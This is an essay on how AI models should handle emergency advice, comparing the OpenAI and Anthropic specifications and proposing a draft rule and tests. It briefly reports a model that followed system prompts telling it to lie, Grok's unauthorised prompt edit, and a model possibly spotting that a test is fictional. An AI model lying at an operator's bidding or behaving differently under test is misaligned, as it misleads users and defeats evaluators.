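Under the draft rules, an assistant is an adviser and the user makes the decision. It should ask for missing context, but give a recommendation if the user wants one and it knows enough. When a decision is unusually important, the assistant can ask whether the user should decide so quickly, alone or with so little information. It may raise something the user has overlooked if it says openly that this is a separate point. If it disagrees with the user, it should say so briefly and then help anyway, unless helping would be harmful.

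In one scenario, an aide to a US senator has to choose two or three priorities from about a dozen health bills. The senator wants bills that can pass and that voters in her state will like. Forethought's example of a good answer first recommends bills based on those criteria, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that does badly on both but could matter enormously in another pandemic. When the author tried the scenario on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a couple of them mentioned that bill's effect, but only in passing.

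The assistants did worse in other scenarios. In one, the head of an AI company asked whether to pause development because its newest model might be deceptive. The assistants mostly analysed the strategic situation in great detail and rarely questioned how the decision was being made or pointed out the user's likely biases. When an executive asked how to divide computing power between teams in an upcoming meeting, the assistants focused on the teams' plans and did not ask whether a meeting was the right way to decide.

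The note covers only four scenarios and compares the assistants' answers with ones its author preferred, so it cannot show how common the fault is. But British advisers had a similar problem in 2020, when officials overwhelmed the modellers with requests about very specific policies while the government's overall aim remained unclear.

Questioning the process also takes time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. An assistant that always advised wider consultation could lengthen such delays. In an emergency it should suggest something the user can do before the deadline, such as phoning the health director in the next 20 minutes.

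Forethought suggests asking whether the user would thank the assistant for challenging them, now or in hindsight. Hindsight is the better test, because a question that prevents a mistake may annoy a mayor who wants quick approval.

### Whether better advice would have helped

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI advisers could have greatly improved the response to COVID-19. He imagines advisers that are far better than today's and that everyone agrees are reliable. They would have told local officials in Wuhan to report the first unexplained illnesses at once. They would have told President Trump that his best chance of re-election was to spend much more on vaccines and to speed up testing with challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers. The public could see the same advice, so a leader's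 decision to ignore it would look more like accounting fraud than an honest mistake.

One objection is that leaders often had good advice and did not act on it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the British government lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. The Welsh government heard on 5 October that it needed tighter restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a lockdown. Northern Ireland chose a four-week closure when its advisers wanted six weeks.

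Bad incentives explain some of these failures better than others. In Northern Ireland, ministers split along nationalist and unionist lines in a March 2020 vote on whether to announce school closures, and no adviser could have removed each party's incentive to oppose the other. In London, Johnson announced the second lockdown six weeks after advisers had first recommended restrictions, and Hallett attributes much of the delay to his habit of changing his mind.

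Shulman answers that public advice would change leaders' incentives, because voters would punish those who ignored it. This could work if voters on both sides trusted the adviser, but in a divisive emergency many would not. Advice on how to win re-election helps the public only when the popular choice is also a good one, as it may have been with faster vaccines.

Still, some advice was missing, above all on the economy, and some may have been wrong. The BBC reports that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former adviser, rejects the inquiry's account and says that in early 2020 the experts "advised us to do almost nothing". An assistant that relied on those experts would probably have repeated any mistakes they made. It could have helped more with the missing economic analysis, but could have done little for a minister who had read good advice and didn't want to follow it.

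Shulman also sees a benefit in the fact that politicians could cite an AI system to deflect blame for controversial decisions. British ministers used science in much the same way, saying some version of "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences in the first month of the crisis. Hallett criticises the phrase because it obscured ministers' responsibility for their own choices. "The AI recommended it" would be worse, since reporters could at least question the scientists who stood beside the ministers. If a mayor asks for help with an announcement, the assistant should write "I have decided" and then give the mayor's reasons.

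### A mayor at nine in the evening

Imagine a mayor in November 2020 who writes at 9 p.m., "Our hospital is nearly full. Should I close the markets tomorrow?"

The assistant should ask only questions whose answers could change its advice: "Do you have the power to close them yourself? Which ones are indoors? What does your health director recommend, and why? When do the traders need to know?" It should not ask for a month of infection data, which the mayor can't find tonight and which probably wouldn't change the decision.

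The mayor replies that the town has 40 stalls in a covered hall and 80 in an open square, and that a mayor's order can close either for up to 14 days. The health director wants both closed because hospital admissions have doubled in two weeks. The traders each take in about $300 a day and start loading their vans at 5 a.m.

| Option | Lost sales per day | Main risk | What the mayor cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
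| Keep both open | None | Infections in the crowded hall | Any illness and deaths that follow |
| Close the hall only | $12,000 | Shoppers crowd into the square | Hall traders' lost income |
| Close both | $36,000 | Shoppers move to indoor supermarkets | Spoiled stock, and any traders who go out of business |

The mayor can reopen the hall next week but can't undo infections people catch there tomorrow. With the hospital nearly full, that is a good reason to close the hall first. It is a weaker reason to close the square, where the risk of infection is lower and a long closure could do permanent damage. An order that expires after seven days is easier to reverse than an open-ended one, because the mayor has to justify extending it.

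A week is too short to show whether the closure worked. Restrictions take time to affect case numbers, and the evidence on both their benefits and harms is weak, according to a paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The review on day seven should therefore look at what the mayor can observe by then, such as free hospital beds, crowding in the square and supermarkets, and how the traders are coping.

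The assistant could then recommend:

"I'd close the covered hall for seven days from tomorrow, keep the square open with the stalls spread out, and move as many hall traders outside as you can. I'm fairly confident that the hall is the bigger danger, but I can't tell you how many infections this will prevent. Your health director wants the square closed too, so I'd call now and ask whether anyone has traced infections to it. If they have, I'd close both. If protecting the traders' income matters more to you than reducing the risk to the hospital, you could keep the hall open with a strict limit on numbers. You'd need to decide by 10:30 for the traders to hear tonight."

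If the mayor decides to close both anyway, the assistant should say once that it would have kept the square open, and then help write the order.

It should also offer a short note for the town's records, listing the facts the mayor supplied, the options and the reason for the choice. British officials discussed policy on WhatsApp during the pandemic, and Hallett describes how this led to a misunderstanding in March 2020 about testing people without symptoms. A late-night conversation with an assistant could easily lead to a similar misunderstanding. With a written note, the health director can check the facts in the morning and correct any mistakes the mayor or the assistant made.

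## Writing the behaviour into a specification

Because a developer can't sit in on the mayor's conversation, it has to decide months earlier how its assistant should behave and write that into its specification. OpenAI's specification relies more on ranked rules, and Anthropic's relies more on the model's judgment. Both leave open some of the questions that would come up first in an emergency.

### OpenAI's ranked rules

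OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules, which mostly forbid serious harm. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, rank second, followed by instructions from businesses that build on the model and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank last, and the context of a conversation alone can override them. If two instructions conflict, the assistant should follow the one with more authority.

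OpenAI's rule on objectivity is a user-level default. On a factual question, the assistant should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws and views without taking a side, except on grave violations of human rights such as slavery. OpenAI also forbids false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and it considers refusing to discuss a polarising topic a way of pursuing an agenda.

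Only an explicit instruction can switch off a user-level default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". But the instruction can come from a business as well as from the user. In OpenAI's example, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model then argues against it to a user who may not know about the instruction. A talk-radio station could similarly tell a model to argue one side of the debate over restaurant closures.

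OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its own products, including ChatGPT, where it says it will never use system messages (its own hidden instructions) to compromise objectivity on purpose. The promise covers a resident who asks ChatGPT about the restaurants but not one who asks the radio station's assistant. It also has an exception for legal compliance, so a government that wanted ChatGPT to stop contradicting its health ministry could try to pass a law requiring that. OpenAI has committed to being open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, so users should at least find out.

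The company has revised the document twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December update mainly concerned teenagers, and the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. The August change would help in an emergency, because chatbots did badly when Suzgun and colleagues put a false detail into a question. Neither announcement mentions a change to the rule on objectivity.

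### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) addresses Claude directly and explains the reasons for most of its instructions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and, like most professionals who deal with the public, not volunteer its opinions. It should also stay accurate and complete on sensitive topics, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

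Anthropic is more direct than OpenAI about how its model should treat officials and experts. It wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies", and it wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic calls a deliberately vague answer meant to avoid controversy or placate someone "epistemic cowardice" and counts it as a breach of honesty. A model that followed these instructions on 28 March 2020 would have told users that the WHO's denial of airborne spread went further than its evidence.

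Claude should be more conventional in what it does than in what it says. One of several reasons Askell and colleagues give is that an AI system may repeat its errors across many conversations. Claude could, for example, tell a nurse that it doubts a ministry's advice on masks. If it were running the hospital's ordering system, it should raise the same doubt with the staff but leave the mask order unchanged.

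Businesses can also adjust Claude's defaults. For example, they can have it produce one-sided material for debate practice, but they cannot have it give users false information that could deceive them or endanger their health. The radio station could probably get a one-sided case for opening restaurants from either company's model. OpenAI tells its model to comply with businesses "without trying to police the truth" and relies on its usage policies to deal with businesses that mislead people. Anthropic's approach is better suited to an emergency, because false infection figures could harm people before anyone enforced a policy.

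### Questions the two documents leave open

OpenAI wants the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These usually go together, but in late March 2020 nearly every health agency accepted the WHO's poorly supported view that COVID-19 was not generally airborne. The rule does not settle which should count for more when the two conflict.

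Some factual findings are politically divisive. At a rally on 30 October 2020, President Trump told supporters that doctors earned more money when a patient died of COVID-19, and by then the death toll had become a partisan issue. Both companies ask for accuracy on facts and restraint on politics. A model has to classify a question as factual before it can apply the right instruction, and a question that mentions the president looks political. A model could also misapply Anthropic's test of whether a consensus exists, because the public may be bitterly divided over something that almost no researcher disputes.

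The documents give little guidance on what to do when official bodies conflict. OpenAI tells the assistant to rely on "reliable sources", but in January 2026 a parent asking about flu vaccines would have found that the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed, and most people would have called both reliable a year earlier. Claude's permission to disagree with either body doesn't help it choose between them.

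OpenAI also asks its assistant to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user asks. This keeps most conversations pleasant, but it is probably the wrong default in an emergency, given what van der Bles and colleagues found about vague words and numerical ranges.

### Pressure from governments

Government rules can affect what a developer writes into its specification. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas",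 and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

As head of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) turned this into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies must give staff a way to report answers that violate them. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The instructions exempt national security systems and lapse after two years unless the budget office extends them. Agencies have since issued their own guidance, such as the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

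A good emergency rule would satisfy both principles as written, but the buyer judges whether the seller has complied. Suppose the health department buys an assistant that tells people vaccines don't cause autism, while the CDC's website suggests that they may. The assistant's answer satisfies the truth-seeking principle, but the department decides whether to complain, and the company could lose the contract. The instructions cover only what the government buys, not the ordinary version of ChatGPT, but a company may still prefer to train a single model for both that won't offend its largest customer.

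Agencies may also ask to see a model's hidden instructions, especially those on handling incomplete or contradictory information. The public has no such right, even for the government's own chatbot, America.gov.

Governments can pressure AI companies even without a neutrality rule. According to the University of Oxford, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 because the company would not let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Although the dispute had nothing to do with health advice, a company that has seen it will consider the consequences before letting its assistant contradict a government in a pandemic.

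The closest legal precedent from the pandemic is *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. They had not shown that officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts, because the platforms had their own reasons to do so. They had also not shown that officials were likely to cause more restrictions in the future. The court therefore did not decide when urging becomes unlawful coercion.

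The case was settled in March 2026. The government agreed that the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency would not coerce social media companies into removing content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that the terms last ten years, cover only five platforms and protect only the accounts of the people who sued and the official accounts of Missouri and Louisiana. Agencies may still call a post wrong if they attach no threat. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, stresses that the settlement contains no judicial finding or admission that a "censorship regime" existed.

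Government pressure on an assistant's developer would be even harder to challenge in court than pressure on a social media platform. The author of a removed post usually notices and has a reason to complain, but when a company changes its assistant's answer, no outside author loses anything and users never see the answer they would otherwise have received. The company could sue if officials had threatened it, but a company that gave in quietly would be unlikely to want to. Disclosure by the developer therefore has to serve much of the purpose that lawsuits serve for social media.

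Some contact with officials is useful. If a health officer tells OpenAI that ChatGPT is giving out last week's isolation rule, the company should check the claim as it would a tip from a hospital or a user, and fix any error within the hour.

### Who may change the answers

A developer can change an assistant's behaviour by retraining the model, revising the specification or editing the system prompt. Editing the prompt is by far the fastest, and it is the change outsiders are least likely to notice.

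xAI learned this in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. The company said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, getting round its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor answers around the clock. The prompt it then published told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". As a policy for emergencies, general scepticism is no better than general deference, because neither helps the assistant to tell the WHO's good advice from its bad advice.

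OpenAI lets any employee propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments must approve the final version. This suits a long document but may be too slow for the second day of an outbreak. Anthropic leaves the final say on oversight to its own official decision-making processes, but says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. Both companies are promising to restrain themselves. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, includes the objection that publishing a specification means little unless the company also commits to keep publishing the one it actually uses, because otherwise it could later train its models on a secret text without breaking any promise.

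For an emergency, a developer could set up a faster procedure with tighter limits. Any change would need approval from two named senior people, at least one with scientific training and neither from the team that deals with governments. They could add a source of data, correct a factual error or put a warning at the top of certain answers, but they could not tell the assistant to support a policy or to stop mentioning criticism of one.

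The company would publish each change within a day, including its exact wording, the reason for it, the name of any government or company that requested it, and its end date. If publishing the wording would help someone carry out an attack, the company could withhold the details but should still announce that it made a change. Users who ask about the subject should see a short notice with a link.

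Every change should expire after 30 days unless the same people renew it in public. Facebook's ban on claims that the virus was man-made lasted three and a half months. With a 30-day limit, someone would have had to defend the ban again by 10 March 2021, though it might have survived that review.

### A draft rule

A developer could fill these gaps with a rule of eight clauses, written as instructions to the assistant:

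1. Work out which parts of the question concern facts, forecasts, values, law or a personal decision, and treat each part accordingly. Don't treat a factual question as political just because politicians argue about it.
2. Search before answering anything that may have changed. Go to the study, the data or the text of the order where you can, and judge an official claim by the evidence for it.
3. Give the date of the evidence and of any rule. If you find nothing recent, say how old your information is.
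4. When authorities disagree, name them, explain what each one advises and why, and say which has the better evidence. Don't decide by rank, party or number of supporters. Always state the rule that binds the user.
5. On facts, give your own conclusion when the evidence supports one, with a probability or range where it helps, your main reason and what would change your mind. Estimate a policy's effects only when asked. Don't endorse a policy when the dispute is mainly about values, but if the user is responsible for the decision, you may recommend the option that best serves their stated aim.
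6. If anyone may be in immediate danger, begin with what they should do now.
7. If an earlier answer was wrong or has become outdated, give the old claim, the new one, what changed and what to do differently. Change your answer because of evidence, not because the user insists.
8. If an instruction limits you to one body's guidance, tell the user. Never follow an instruction to state a falsehood to users or hide a danger from them.

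Clause 6 and the second sentence of clause 8 should be rules that nobody can override. The rest can be defaults. A county health department could still run a service that gives only the county's guidance, as long as the service tells users so. The exception in clause 5 for people who have to decide follows Forethought's draft for such conversations.

The rule applies at all times, whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. Governments declare emergencies late or for political reasons, and a company that could choose when to activate the rule would face pressure over that choice. The clauses do no harm in ordinary times, when most questions need only the first three and can be answered in one sentence.

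Clause 4 is the riskiest because it requires the assistant to compare evidence that may have divided experts, and a wrong comparison will reach everyone who asks. The alternatives are to pick one authority in advance or to list them all without comment, but the vaccine dispute shows the weakness of both. A parent or a doctor can spot a mistake if the assistant gives its reason.

### Two questions, answered well and badly

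Examples convey much of what a specification requires. OpenAI pairs many of its rules with a reply that complies and one that doesn't, often to a hard question, to show the model and the public where each rule's boundary lies.

For the first pair, suppose a user asks on 1 November 2020, "Are they exaggerating COVID deaths to hurt the president?" This reply complies:

"No, and the official count may be too low. The CDC estimated on 20 October that about 299,000 more Americans than usual had died between late January and 3 October. Death certificates list COVID-19 as the cause of about 198,000 of those deaths. Some certificates will be wrong, and some of the other deaths happened because people avoided hospitals. But the 299,000 figure counts deaths from every cause, so doctors can't inflate it by writing 'COVID' on a form. How well the president has handled the pandemic is a separate question."

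This one does not:

"The number of COVID-19 deaths is a politically sensitive topic. Some people believe hospitals have financial reasons to overstate the number, while others trust the official figures. It's a good idea to consult a range of sources and draw your own conclusions."

The second reply breaks clause 1 by treating a count of deaths as an opinion, and clause 5 by withholding a conclusion that the evidence supports. The first reply never criticises the president, and it gives sceptical readers a reason to believe the figure even if they don't trust the doctors who fill in the death certificates. This makes it fair to the president's supporters, although the second reply may look fairer.

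For the second pair, suppose a parent asks in early February 2026, "The CDC dropped the flu shot for kids. Does my four-year-old still need one?" This reply complies:

"I'd still get your child the flu vaccine, unless they've had a severe allergic reaction to one before. In January the CDC stopped recommending it for every child, and now advises parents to discuss it with a clinician. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommends it for all children from six months. The CDC made the change after comparing other countries' schedules, and I can't find any new evidence that the vaccine has become less safe or effective. It won't prevent every case of flu, but it makes serious illness less likely."

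This one does not:

"The CDC no longer recommends flu vaccines for children, so your child doesn't need one."

The short answer accepts the parent's mistaken premise, leaves out the Academy and gives no date. A reply telling the parent to ignore the CDC because of who runs the health department would also break clause 4, since it would judge the advice by its author without looking at the evidence.

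### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They also worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, may learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself first. A rule such as "Always refer health questions to the authorities" could have the same effect, and the model might then become evasive about contracts and car repairs too.

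OpenAI replies that intelligence alone cannot determine how to trade off values people disagree about. A written rule also lets the public tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. If ChatGPT declines to say whether a town should have closed its restaurants, a reader of the Model Spec can see that OpenAI probably intended this and argue for changing it. People can't challenge the model's judgment in the same way if it makes a new one in each conversation.

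In practice, the companies' approaches are more alike than this suggests. OpenAI uses mostly defaults and examples, and accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything. Anthropic has a short list of absolute prohibitions, and thinks firm rules make sense when errors would do great harm, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. A divisive emergency meets all three conditions, because one mistake reaches millions of people, the disease is new to the model, and governments and campaigners have strong reasons to try to manipulate it.

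That argument supports fixed rules about procedure but gives little support to fixed rules about content. The rule "Follow the WHO on how the virus spreads" would have looked prudent in February 2020 but would have misled people by the end of March. "Give the date and judge the claim by its evidence" would have worked in both months, and would also apply to a chemical leak or a contaminated water supply. A developer should therefore set rules for how the assistant reaches and presents an answer, and leave the answer itself to judgment.

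Procedural rules also make it easier to check whether the assistant complies. A tester can see at once whether a reply gives a date, but deciding whether it showed good judgment takes an expert, and two experts may disagree. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI already uses to check compliance with its whole specification.

### Agreeing on the rule beforehand

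Even a well-written rule may fail if half the public believes its opponents wrote it. MacAskill and Davidson describe a constitutional crisis in which a head of state issues an order that may be illegal, the branches of government disagree, and the army and police depend on AI systems. In one version, a company wrote the systems' rules alone and never tested them on such a case, so nobody knows what the systems will do. The uncertainty worsens the crisis as factions compete for power. In the other version, constitutional scholars, military leaders and both parties helped to write the rules, and the developer tested the systems on thousands of crises. The factions know what the systems will do, and they accepted the principles before knowing whom the principles would favour.

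MacAskill and Davidson call this approach "compromise alignment". The developer looks for behaviour that a broad coalition of powerful groups can accept, gets their agreement early and, ideally, lets them verify that the models comply.

The same reasoning applies to a pandemic, though it is a less dramatic test. A developer could bring together people who wanted schools open in 2020 and people who wanted them closed, along with doctors, teachers, business owners and local officials from both parties. It would show them the draft rule and a few dozen sample replies, some about real disputes and some about invented ones with the parties swapped. Participants would mark every reply they thought unfair and suggest a better one. OpenAI has revised parts of the Model Spec in response to public input, but asking people for comments is much easier than getting opponents to accept the same text.

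American politics may have made agreement easier. In 2020 Democrats were generally more willing than Republicans to follow the CDC, but many Democrats have rejected its advice since the changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. Each party has now strongly opposed some of the agency's advice, and neither knows who will run the agency when the next pandemic begins, so neither has much reason to want an assistant that always repeats the CDC.

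The two sides may agree on vague wording, such as "Respect the evidence", and then disagree about how to apply it to the first real case. The participants should therefore approve sample replies as well as clauses. It would be worse if they bargained over facts. One side might accept a sentence on masks in return for describing a link between vaccines and autism as an open question. The developer should refuse any such deal and limit the negotiation to procedure, tone and how replies describe values.

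MacAskill and Davidson want agreement from "those with hard power", mainly governments. That makes sense for rules about armies, but for health advice it would give the most influence to the bodies whose claims the assistant has to check. Officials should therefore be one group among many and have no veto. A government that dislikes the result could still threaten the company later, but it would have to attack a published text that members of its own party had helped to write.

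## Testing the behaviour before and during an emergency

The people who helped write a rule will want proof that the assistant follows it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or have unintended effects, and a model that behaves well in familiar situations may behave differently in new ones, such as the first week of an unknown disease. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and what they do to ensure this. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some such results, mostly from tests about ordinary politics.

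### Tests of political fairness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from pairs of requests that differ only in their political side. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from essays to jokes. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether a model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, two Claude models on 95% and 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Gemini and GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so the ranking is a poor guide to the products people use.

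Scores have risen since. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slight improvement over Opus 5. The automated news site The Stochastic Parrot reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that the company's figure for its 5.5 models was 99% by October. The site also ran its own test of 36 prompt pairs, in which an outside judge passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. That test is too small to confirm or refute the 99% figure, because even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

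In an emergency, a model could score very well on mirrored prompts and still mislead people. If it argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't, the grader would probably pass the pair. A model can also become less honest as it becomes fairer. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to lie. A radio station that wanted its assistant to play down infection figures could exploit this weakness.

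OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies the user's tone as well. For each of 100 topics, OpenAI wrote five versions of a question, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the worst scores for two older models were 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly in replies to emotional prompts, and angry liberal prompts increased it more than angry conservative ones.

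That is closer to a pandemic, when many users will be frightened or furious. But OpenAI tested the model without web search, which assistants rely on heavily at the start of an emergency. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because people seldom ask slanted political questions. It would probably rise in an emergency, as more people asked them, even if the model stayed the same.

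Both companies concentrated on American politics. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish test in which researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues, then compared the texts with the parties' positions. Most of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. A middle position is reasonable on taxes, but it is no safer than either end on a factual question such as whether a virus is airborne, because the answer doesn't depend on what the parties believe.

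### Tests of compliance and search

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, which Guo and Wolfe describe, use 596 prompts to test 225 requirements. Each prompt comes with a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%.

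The test has fewer than three prompts per requirement on average, so it gives a broad picture but can't show whether a model reliably meets any one requirement. A model that violates a requirement 20% of the time will still pass three prompts in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Guo and Wolfe also used simple everyday scenarios and gave every prompt equal weight, so a badly formatted poem counts as much as bad advice about a fever.

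Anthropic has tested whether its models search the web when they should. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two models searched for 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions about the midterm elections. In a pandemic, an answer written without a search might give last month's isolation rule.

An assistant that runs a search must also judge the sources it finds. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit of seven chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 answers about elections, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Campaigners could easily set up similar sites about hospitals and vaccines.

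A developer should run all of these tests on the finished product, including its system prompt, because the model alone can behave very differently. For example, in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one Anthropic uses on its website.

### Replaying spring 2020

Unlike the tests above, a replay test checks whether an assistant can judge an official claim on limited evidence. The tester picks a past date, gives the assistant only documents available by then, and compares its advice with what people later learned.

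The file for 28 March 2020 would include the WHO's denial of airborne spread and the laboratory study of fine particles. The file for 30 March would add the newspaper report on the choir outbreak. A good assistant would question the WHO's certainty on the 28th and doubt it more on the 30th.

The tester should choose documents by a fixed rule, such as the top results in a news archive for each question, because someone who picks them by hand will tend to include the studies that turned out to matter. Saved copies are safer than live web pages, which their owners may have edited since publication.

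The bigger problem is that current models were trained on text that reveals how the pandemic went. Telling a model to forget this does not remove that information, so it may call the virus airborne for reasons nobody had in March 2020. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, measured the same problem in stock forecasts. They trained twelve small models from scratch, each on text up to a different year between 2013 and 2024, and had them rate 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When a model's training text ended before the year of the headline, a one-standard-deviation rise in its rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. For a model trained on text from the whole period, the figure was 0.330, about 17% more.

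Their 2019 model would suit a COVID-19 replay well if it were more capable. The versions they report in detail scored 23% to 24% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents similar models with a chat interface, and offers them as a conservative lower bound on how well a model can forecast without leaked knowledge. The largest model in the yearly series surveyed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by commercial standards. Such models can show how much hindsight inflates a replay score, but not how ChatGPT or Claude would have advised people in 2020.

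A partial solution is to replay events from after the model's training ended. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so with live search switched off, its answers cannot draw on the White House vaccine order of 10 August. These replays become outdated whenever a developer releases a newer model, and the tester may wait months to find out which answers were right. When replaying events from 2020, the tester should give credit only for conclusions that the supplied documents support, even if another conclusion later proved true.

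### A disease that does not exist

An assistant can't answer questions about an invented emergency from memory. Suppose "Orlin fever" breaks out in Tesmar, an imaginary country with a health ministry, an independent institute of doctors and two main political parties. The tester writes the official statements, several studies of uneven quality and a few rumours, and gives the assistant a search tool that finds only these pages.

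Orlin fever should differ from COVID-19 in ways that change which advice is right. If it spreads mainly through food, for example, an assistant that recommends masks and open windows is repeating advice from the last pandemic without reading the evidence. The ministry should be right in half of the versions and wrong in the other half, so that an assistant can't do well by always trusting officials or by never trusting them.

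The tester can also check conditional forecasts by simulating the outbreak on a computer. For example, the tester can run the same outbreak with and without a restaurant closure and compare the difference in outcomes with the assistant's estimate.

A simulation leaves out much of what people do, such as meeting at home when restaurants close, unless its designer thinks to include it, so a good score would be only modest evidence about real closures. A model may also detect that Tesmar is fictional and treat the exercise as a puzzle, which is a reason to run replay tests too.

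### Swapping the party, the user and the facts

In the next test, the tester attributes the same guidance to governments of opposite parties. A Republican governor closes restaurants in one prompt and a Democratic governor does so in the other, with identical hospital figures and studies. The tester should also write pairs in which each governor keeps restaurants open, because an assistant may have learned to associate one party with closures. Anthropic's mirrored prompts swap the view that a user wants help with, so they could fail to detect an assistant that excuses a weak order from one party and criticizes the same order from the other.

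Another set of prompts repeats the same question but varies the views of the person asking. In each version, a parent asks whether to keep a child at home. One parent adds that the ministry is hysterical, another that it is hiding how bad things are, and a third adds nothing. The assistant can address a different worry in each reply, but the facts, probabilities and recommendation should stay the same.

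An assistant can pick up users' views even when they don't state them. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an experiment by a Princeton team just before the midterms. Through a browser extension, 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same political questions in their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, so most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

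That shift is small, and the team calls its results preliminary. But users would hardly notice it, and in an emergency it would push a divided town further apart. A tester who sends questions to a model with no history would miss it. The test set should therefore include accounts with months of conversations from invented users, some who distrust the government and some who trust it. Testers should also ask every question more than once, as the Princeton team did, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

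In the last test, the guidance changes mid-conversation. The assistant first reads that people with Orlin fever must isolate for five days. Two questions later, the tester adds a new order that raises this to ten. The assistant should say that its earlier answer no longer applies and explain why. In one control version, the user insists that the rule is ten days without providing an order. In another, the tester adds a ten-day order that is dated last year. In both, the assistant should stay with five days and offer to check for a newer order.

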